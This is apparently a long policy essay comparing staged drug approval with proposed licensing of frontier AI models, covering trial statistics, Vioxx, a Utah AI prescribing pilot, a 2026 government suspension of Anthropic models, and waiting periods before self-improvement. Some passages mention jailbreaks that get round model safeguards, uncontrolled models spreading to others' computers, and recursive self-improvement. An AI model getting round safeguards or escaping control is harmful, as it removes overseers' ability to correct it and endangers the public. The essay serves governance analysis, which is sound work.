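| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | A range of doses that people tolerate |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Signs that the drug works at a tolerable dose |
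| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Controlled trials showing benefits that outweigh the harms |
| Sale | Anyone with a prescription | Continued sale depends on what doctors and researchers observe |

Researchers use animal studies mainly to set the first human dose. They find the highest dose that does no visible harm, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide by a safety factor of at least ten. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram in rats, they divide it by 6.2, the standard conversion for rats, to get about 8. Dividing by ten gives 0.8 milligrams per kilogram, or 48 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

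Phase 1 trials usually start with a few people at the lowest dose and raise it only if they stay well. In a London trial in 2006, six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. The researchers dosed them about ten minutes apart, so all six had the drug before the first fell ill. All six suffered organ failure but survived. European regulators afterwards advised researchers to dose one volunteer first and wait before dosing the others.

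In phase 2, patients with the disease take the drug, and researchers look for the best dose. In phase 3, they usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, so that any difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. In many of these trials, an independent committee reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping early. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass phase 3, so roughly 6 in 100 pass all three.

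After approval, companies must report serious and unexpected side effects, and the FDA can demand further studies, add warnings or withdraw the drug. Approval also changes the default, because the company may then keep selling the drug unless somebody acts.

### Why no one needs an estimate first

Suppose nobody knows whether a new drug kills one patient in two or one in a million. If researchers give it to one person at a time, wait long enough for any harm to appear, and stop at the first death, at most one person dies, whatever the true rate is.

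Real trials treat people in groups, so the size of the group limits how many can be harmed. An official deciding on a phase 1 trial has to judge only whether the early evidence justifies exposing a few consenting volunteers, whereas deciding on the first day whether ten million people could take the drug would require knowing the odds of harm. By the time the FDA weighs benefits against harms for the whole population, the trials have measured both.

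These measurements have limits, which can be estimated with the same rule of thumb used for tests without a failure. If *n* independent patients show no case of an injury, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For an injury with rate *r*, the chance that all *n* patients escape it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Finding no cases in 100 patients therefore rules out rates above about 3%, and finding none in 3,000 rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000.

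If ten million people then take the drug, an injury that affects slightly fewer than 1 in 1,000 could still harm almost 10,000 of them. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients. Harms that develop slowly are even harder to rule out. Under international guidelines for drugs that people take for years, companies should treat about 1,500 people in all, but only 100 of them for a full year. For an injury that takes a year to appear, *n* is therefore 100 and the limit is 3%.

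### An AI system that prescribes acne treatments

Utah is applying the same pattern to software. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system examines photographs of an adult's face and prescribes creams or gels for mild to moderate acne. The system can choose only from a fixed list of treatments, and patients who need pills see a clinician.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's plan to introduce AI prescriptions in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. The system then issues prescriptions itself for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every side effect and every case the system refers to them.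 To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

Other accounts differ on details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians check the last-stage sample weekly. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second group as the next 500 or so patients, which would make about 600 in all.

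If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the 3/*n* rule puts the true rate below about 3%. If there are still none after 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%, and after 600 to 0.5%. These limits are weak guarantees for a product that many thousands might use, since a 0.5% rate would mean 500 serious reactions among 100,000 people. Utah can accept them because doctors already have decades of experience with the treatments, and the pilot only has to show whether the software chooses well among those treatments.

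The first stage provides less evidence about that than one might infer from the 3%. Physicians can correct a bad prescription before anyone uses it, so a lack of injuries depends on their review as well as on the software. The stage does measure how often physicians disagree with the software. If they reject 5 of 100 prescriptions, the company meets its 95% target, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

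The last stage will not catch rare mistakes quickly. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is badly wrong, a 10% sample will include a bad one only about once every ten months, though a patient may report a problem sooner.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that Utah officials published on 24 November. Under the draft, checking a sample, or checking after the patient has the prescription, would not count as meaningful review. A system that prescribed on those terms could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, as Nolla's does now. Nolla's agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months, includes a statement that the state does not endorse the product, and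 forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm. The agreement cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the software is a medical device that needed the FDA's review.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has progressed slowly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious incidents after about three months, but clinicians were still authorising every request.

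### When small trials are informative

Approval in stages depends on having many separate cases, harms that are observable before the next stage begins, and early harms small enough to accept. Acne cream suits this method unusually well because one patient's rash does not cause another's, the rash appears within days or weeks, and the patient can stop using the cream.

Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, failed the second condition. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for about three decades to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in these women's daughters. The cancer typically appeared when the daughters were in their teens or early twenties, so a three-year trial would have missed it however many mothers took part.

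One patient's use of an antibiotic can affect other people. Every patient in a trial may recover without trouble, but when millions of people use the drug, resistant bacteria develop and infect people who never took it. A trial of 3,000 patients cannot measure this harm because it depends on the total amount used.

Software departs from these assumptions in two ways. Every patient in the Utah pilot depends on the same model, so if the model misjudges an uncommon skin condition, it will probably do so in everyone who has it. If none of the first 600 patients has that condition, the trial won't reveal the error. And when the developer updates the model, the earlier results apply only to the old version, so a cautious regulator would restart the patient count after any substantial change.

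The third condition matters most for proposals to license frontier models the way governments license drugs. A phase 1 trial is acceptable because the worst result is the death of a few volunteers. A small trial would not limit the harm if the first failure could spread far beyond its participants.

### What the trials missed about Vioxx

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, after trials with about 5,000 patients. Its maker, Merck, had designed it to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. About 20 million Americans took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

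The 3/*n* rule could not have revealed this harm, because it applies only to injuries patients would not otherwise have. Heart attacks are common in people who take painkillers, so researchers had to show that Vioxx patients had more of them than similar patients not taking the drug. In the trial that led to the withdrawal, about 2,600 people took Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Those on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo.

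A shorter trial could easily have missed a difference of that size. With 1,500 patients in each group for six months, the same rates would produce about 11 events on Vioxx and 6 on the placebo, a gap that chance alone could explain. The difference in rates is very large when applied to millions of users. In 2005 a team led by David Graham of the FDA estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

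There had been earlier warnings. In a trial of about 8,000 people that Merck published in 2000, 20 patients on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen had heart attacks, although the paper left out three of the Vioxx cases. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and nobody could rule this out because no patients in the trial took a placebo. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in 2002, and sales continued. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials and argued that the danger was clear by the end of 2000.

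Vioxx exposed a weakness in the last stage as well as in the trials. Because the drug was already approved, Merck could go on selling it for almost four years despite an ambiguous result that would have held up approval until the company explained it.

### Did the 1962 law delay useful drugs?

Patients can also die if testing delays a drug that works. The economist Sam Peltzman made the first influential estimate of the harm from such delays in 1973. Companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman's model, based on earlier trends, predicted that the number would have stayed around 40 without the law. He also found little sign that the law had spared patients many useless drugs, because doctors had been quick to abandon those already. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on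 their spending on drugs.

Introductions of new drugs had started falling before the law, however, after a peak in 1959. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which had no such law in the 1960s. Something other than the American law was evidently making discovery harder in both countries, but the law probably accounted for much of the difference between them.

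There were also more useless drugs than Peltzman's result suggests. The law required the FDA to check whether drugs approved since 1938 worked. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Patients who took these had paid for nothing, and some had presumably gone without a treatment that would have helped.

Later research has focused more on the speed of review than on the trials. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approval times fell sharply. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs. The same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data.

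The right amount of evidence also depends on the disease. The usual standard for a trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the FDA should tolerate a chance of roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but less than 2.5% for some milder conditions.

These studies show that the requirements at each stage need regular review, not that the stages were a mistake. Officials have little incentive to undertake that review, because a patient injured by an approved drug can testify before Congress, while the family of someone who died waiting for a drug may never learn that it existed.

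### Selling first and confirming later

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after AIDS patients protested that they would die before trials ended. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on the basis of a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. This adds a stage in which patients can buy the drug before its benefit is confirmed.

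Some patients have gained years from accelerated approval. Imatinib, which made a usually fatal leukaemia manageable, received it in 2001, and later trials confirmed the benefit. The overall record is weaker. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, and reported in 2024 that confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for only 20. The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29, in some cases based on confirmatory trials that had again measured tumours.

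Many confirmatory trials are late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that, of 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials, 35 had a trial past its planned completion date. From 2018 to 2021 public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose trials were overdue. A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry, since the trial can only confirm or end its right to sell it. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when they can get the drug from a pharmacy.

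Removing a drug that fails can take years as well. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested its withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. In December 2022 Congress simplified the withdrawal procedure and allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

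## Licences for frontier AI models

In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told the US Congress that AI needed a regulator like the FDA, and several companies, campaigners and researchers have since proposed licences for frontier models. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what such a regulator would need in order to work. They start from the fact that the FDA can both make a company test a product and refuse permission for the next step because of the results.

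The power to require tests and the power to refuse permission are each much weaker alone. If a company has to run tests but can release the product whatever they show, it has little reason to look hard for faults. An agency that can refuse permission but never sees a test result has nothing to base a refusal on. When an agency has both powers, companies test more, because it usually wants more evidence than they would collect for themselves. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to keep the goodwill of the officials who will judge the next one. AI companies replace their best models every few months, which should make that goodwill at least as valuable to them.

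### Gates and thresholds

Unlike a drug that fails in the laboratory, an AI model could cause harm without ever being released. Carpenter and Ezell point out that thieves could copy and use an unreleased model. It could also do damage while the developer's own staff were using it. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a company needs a regulator's explicit approval to market a product and sometimes to develop it, a definition broad enough to cover these dangers.

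No government has a complete scheme of this kind for AI. One could have four gates:

| Gate | Who could use the model | Evidence a regulator might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody yet | Protection against theft, results from smaller models, a plan for halting the run |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Tests of the finished model's abilities, and monitoring of what it does |
| Limited release | Selected organisations | Attempts by outsiders to defeat the safeguards |
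| General release | Anyone | A record of incidents during limited release |

Capability thresholds determine how much evidence a model needs at each gate. A capability threshold is a tested level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a regulator might ask one group of novices using the model and another using a search engine to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a pathogen. The model would reach the threshold if its group succeeded at twice the rate of the search-engine group.

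If 10% succeed with the search engine and 12% with the model, the model is below the threshold and can go on general release with ordinary safeguards. If 30% succeed with the model, the developer must show that its safeguards block such requests before general release, though it might still be allowed to supply a few vetted laboratories. The groups must be large enough, because with 20 people in each, rates of 10% and 30% would mean two successes against six, a difference that chance could easily produce.

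Rules can require safeguards at an earlier stage for more capable models. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of capability in an area such as biology needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

An official can apply a threshold without knowing the probability of an attack, although someone still has to judge how much extra help for novices is tolerable. The larger weakness is that a threshold covers only dangers somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

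### What state and European laws require

California and New York regulate frontier models without requiring developers to get approval at any stage. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

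New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated the ban's removal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the company supported state transparency laws but no longer thinks transparency is sufficient.

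The EU has more power over a dangerous model, though developers do not need its permission before release. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

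The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model can stay on sale while the Commission investigates it, as Vioxx did while the FDA considered its heart risks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

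On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" but creates a threshold and an early review, both nominally voluntary. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that three agencies were to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

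The developer of a covered model would give the government up to 30 days of access before supplying other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. An article in Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have done so, because it invoked no statute that would allow one.

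Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department stopped two models by other means. It sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

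The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely authority. The law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

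Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. The company replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Outsiders could not check this account against the government's evidence.

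If Anthropic was right about jailbreaks, a regulator that blocked a model after any successful one would have the same problem as the FDA under the Delaney Clause, because better testing would find a reason to ban almost everything. A workable threshold would have to specify how much harm a jailbreak makes possible and how much effort it takes.

The controls lasted 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government first let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more closely with the government. GovConWire reports that its commitments included giving officials access before release.

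OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with a small group of partners, having told officials which partners were taking part. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

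### A licence without published rules

Critics on both the right and left think these events amount to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Conner reaches the same conclusion in the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same power to help friends and punish enemies. For example, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

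The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the website Lawfare, noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

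Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the hacking tests would let developers train models to get the desired score and let attackers learn what to try. Officials could still disclose who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can appeal, without revealing the test questions. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

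### What Anthropic would put into law

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model through a process set out in law. Whenever that process is used, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes that most of that judgment come from outside the government.

The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would examine their most capable models, read their unredacted risk reports and publish a review.

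Under one option in the framework, an agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent the agency from abusing these powers, lawmakers could require it to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

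An official can spot a missing report or a rushed evaluation without estimating any probability, so these grounds are useful under deep uncertainty. But the limit on the agency's own judgment means it would have no grounds to stop a model if a properly conducted evaluation could not establish whether the model was dangerous. The developer would have to supply evidence, but that evidence would not have to show that the model was safe.

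In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace of development overall. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports that power but expects disputed judgment calls, given the state of the science.

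| Rules | Who tests | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | The developer | Nothing, though it can impose fines |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Sale in the EU |
| US order of June 2026 | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing under the order itself |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | Release, on the listed grounds |
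| Amodei's November principles | The developer, and the government or licensed evaluators | Training, internal use and release |

The proposals also differ over whether federal law should override state law. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. Anthropic would accept such a block only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own framework, and only for the specific safety functions those rules covered. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and would leave states free to regulate frontier models as they see fit.

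### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Amodei's speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a better successor without human involvement or understanding.

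Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because research continues with the older model. If a new model would let a company do in 50 days what takes 60 with the old one, waiting 60 days to use it sets the company back only ten days. Waiting that long for each of a dozen such models sets it back about 120 days.

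Gould and Bostock (2026) find an effect of similar size with a much more detailed model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, but these estimates suggest that the waiting period alone would gain much less.

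Lifland's figures are also based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applies only to large improvements, a developer could avoid it by making many small ones. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to 63%, although none looks significant alone. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last model that completed a wait.

The wait could still be useful for testing a powerful model before it gets access to the code and computers that will produce the next one. But a fixed wait ends whether or not the tests are reassuring, so access depends on the results only if the agency can extend the wait when the evidence is poor.

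Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligent AI safe may take many years. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### How models differ from medicines

Drug trials limit harm by limiting how many people take the drug. Limiting the number of users protects the public much less if an AI model can cause harm during training or internal use. A single thief could make a stolen copy public, and an uncontrolled model could reach computers whose owners never agreed to take part. The training and internal-use gates therefore have to rely on security and containment, which drug trials hardly need.

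As with Utah's acne software, all users depend on the same model, so a weakness that nobody finds during limited release will be in every copy. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, people everywhere can use it immediately. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that defeated Fable 5's safeguards across many tasks, and planned to detect and stop attacks quickly.

A medicine is also the same molecule in every bottle, whereas a model's abilities change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. The company making those changes may not be the original developer, and may know far less about the model. A regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new licence. Requiring one for every adjustment would overwhelm the regulator, while requiring one only for new models would let companies add dangerous abilities after approval.

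In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. An inspector could then examine a company's security and decision-making without first settling what counts as a new model. Anthropic's framework borrows from both approaches, since it covers companies according to their size and the computing power they use for training.

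A drug is still useful after years of trials, but a model may be obsolete within months, so stages for AI would have to last weeks. That is long enough to catch a jailbreak that users find quickly, but not a harm that develops over a year. Amodei describes even a six-week delay as very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious obstacles are enforcing tests and restrictions, and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe. Doctors know how to measure liver damage and what it leads to, but nobody has comparable experience with loss of control over AI. Enforcement may be easier as long as training needs large data centres, because the companies that run them could notice an unlicensed project. Developers could still move to countries with weaker rules.

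Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing. The first US drug law, in 1906, gave the government no power to stop a new medicine before sale, and the present system took most of a century to develop. European countries once had laxer drug rules and gradually moved towards the American approach. But the FDA acquired its powers after disasters that most people survived. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually is a poor strategy if the worst harm is hard to recover from.

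### Evaluators and deadlines

Governments have far more experience supervising banks than supervising AI companies. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent AI evaluators does not yet exist.

Licensing need not require many evaluators. If five developers each produced six models a year, and each model occupied ten people for six weeks, the work would take 1,800 person-weeks, or about 40 people working full time. Finding qualified people is harder, because AI companies also want to hire them. Evaluators also need access to the model and enough independence to report unwelcome results. Anthropic worries that developers would choose lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to important cases. Paying evaluators from a common industry fund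 could make them less dependent on the company they are assessing.

The default rule determines whether a developer can proceed when an evaluation is late. The US order allows the government up to 30 days of early access, after which a developer can proceed even if officials have not finished. American drug law had a similar default when thalidomide nearly reached the market.

If the law instead required explicit approval, a slow or understaffed agency could hold up harmless models indefinitely, and companies would press for deadlines. The agency could reduce both problems by starting the review period only when it had complete evidence and working access to the model, and pausing it if a test raised a new question. Anthropic's framework offers a comparable protection by treating an evaluator's lack of time as grounds for action. The agency would still need enough staff to notice missing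 evidence and new questions.

A developer may fail to complete the further studies it has promised once it has permission to release a model. Carpenter and Ezell cite an examination of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further study. A regulator could make permission for general release expire unless the developer supplied the promised evidence, so that delay would hurt the developer rather than the public.

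### Who would gain

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests rather than the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought such accusations.

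Large developers can bear the cost of a licence more easily than small ones. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most start-ups, which weakens this objection, but a growing rival would face the full cost soon after crossing them.

A compulsory waiting period could also suit the leading company. If Anthropic alone waits, its competitors catch up, but a law that makes everyone wait would better preserve its lead. Licensed evaluators would gain a guaranteed market, and organisations that the government trusts would get new models before their competitors.

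Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that some sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as business strategy. One of the company's calls for a pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Such motives are a good reason not to let companies choose the thresholds or the people who test their models, but they do not show that the dangers are imaginary or that licences would fail to reduce them.

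## Requirements that a decision can be undone

Approving a model in stages protects the public only if the regulator can still stop it when a later stage goes badly. A reversibility requirement allows an action only if someone can stop it and undo its effects. Officials can check whether a company can recall a product, and how long a recall takes, without estimating the probability of needing one.

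### What "irreversible" can mean

In a trivial sense nobody can undo anything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs only one way, so someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon for good. Lawmakers who worry about irreversible harm mean something narrower, usually one of these:

- Nobody can stop the action. A modified plant may go on spreading after the company that sowed it has closed.
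- Nobody can repair the effect. Merck stopped selling Vioxx in 2004, which did nothing for patients who had already died.
- Money cannot replace the loss. An insurer can pay for a burnt warehouse and leave its owner no worse off. Sunstein argues that people do not value a species on the same scale as money, so no payment makes up for its extinction.

These problems need different remedies, and they do not always occur together. A company may be unable to recall a plant it has released, even if the plant turns out to be harmless. A factory can stop polluting a lake in a day, though the fish may take decades to return. A recall prevents only later harm, and a company's deposit against future harm helps only with losses that money can replace. Losing control of an AI system could be irreversible in all these senses.

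Reversibility also depends on cost. People can restore a felled forest, but sometimes only at great expense. Some permanent losses hardly matter, such as Sunstein's example of a lost wisdom tooth. A law that simply required AI to be "reversible" would be too vague to enforce, but an inspector could check whether a developer was able to end all access to a model within an hour.

### Why an open option is worth paying for

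Two papers explained why it can be better to postpone a decision that nobody can reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, imagined a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to loggers. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If the authorities keep the trees this year, they can still fell them next year, when they know more about what the forest is worth, but if they fell them now, they can't act on what they learn later. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

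In a later restatement, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expressed this extra value as a difference between two averages. If A is the future benefit of keeping the forest and B the future benefit of developing it, then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the average over all the possibilities. The first term is the average result if the planners learn A and B before they choose. The second is the result if they have to choose on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because planners who learn the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them.

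In the earlier maximin example, releasing a technology gained 10 if it was benign and lost 100 if it was harmful. Suppose the release cannot be undone, but the government can first spend 2 on a delay to learn whether the technology is harmful. It then releases a benign technology for a net gain of 8 and holds back a harmful one for a loss of 2. Alternatively, the government might be able to withdraw a harmful technology after release, with the early harm and the cost of withdrawal totaling 5.

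| | Benign | Harmful | Average if the probability of harm is *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final release | 10 | −100 | 10 − 110*p* |
| Wait, then decide | 8 | −2 | 8 − 10*p* |
| Release that can be withdrawn | 10 | −5 | 10 − 15*p* |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is 5%, final release is worth 4.5 on average, so a government that could only choose between final release and no release would release. A government that learned the truth first would gain 10 in 95% of cases and lose nothing in the rest, for an average of 9.5. The option to learn is therefore worth 5, which is more than the 2 given up to have it.

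Let *p* be the probability that the technology is harmful. Waiting loses 2 whether or not it is harmful, but avoids a loss of 100 if it is, so waiting is better than final release when *p* is above 2%. Compared with waiting, a release that can be withdrawn does better by 2 if the technology is benign and worse by 3 if it is harmful, so it is better than waiting when *p* is below 40%.

The government needs to know only whether the probability is above or below each of these thresholds. An adviser who puts *p* at 5% and another who puts it at 30% should both prefer the withdrawable release to waiting, and waiting to final release. An adviser who puts *p* at one in a million would see no reason to wait, but would still have no reason to choose the final release over the withdrawable one, which does just as well if the technology is benign and far better if it is harmful. However, if keeping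 withdrawal possible lowers the value of the outcome by 1 whether the technology is benign or harmful, it is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 1%.

If a government ignored probabilities, its choice would depend on which decision rule it used. It would choose never to release under maximin, because that option's worst outcome is 0, but would wait under minimax regret, because waiting is never more than 2 short of the best result.

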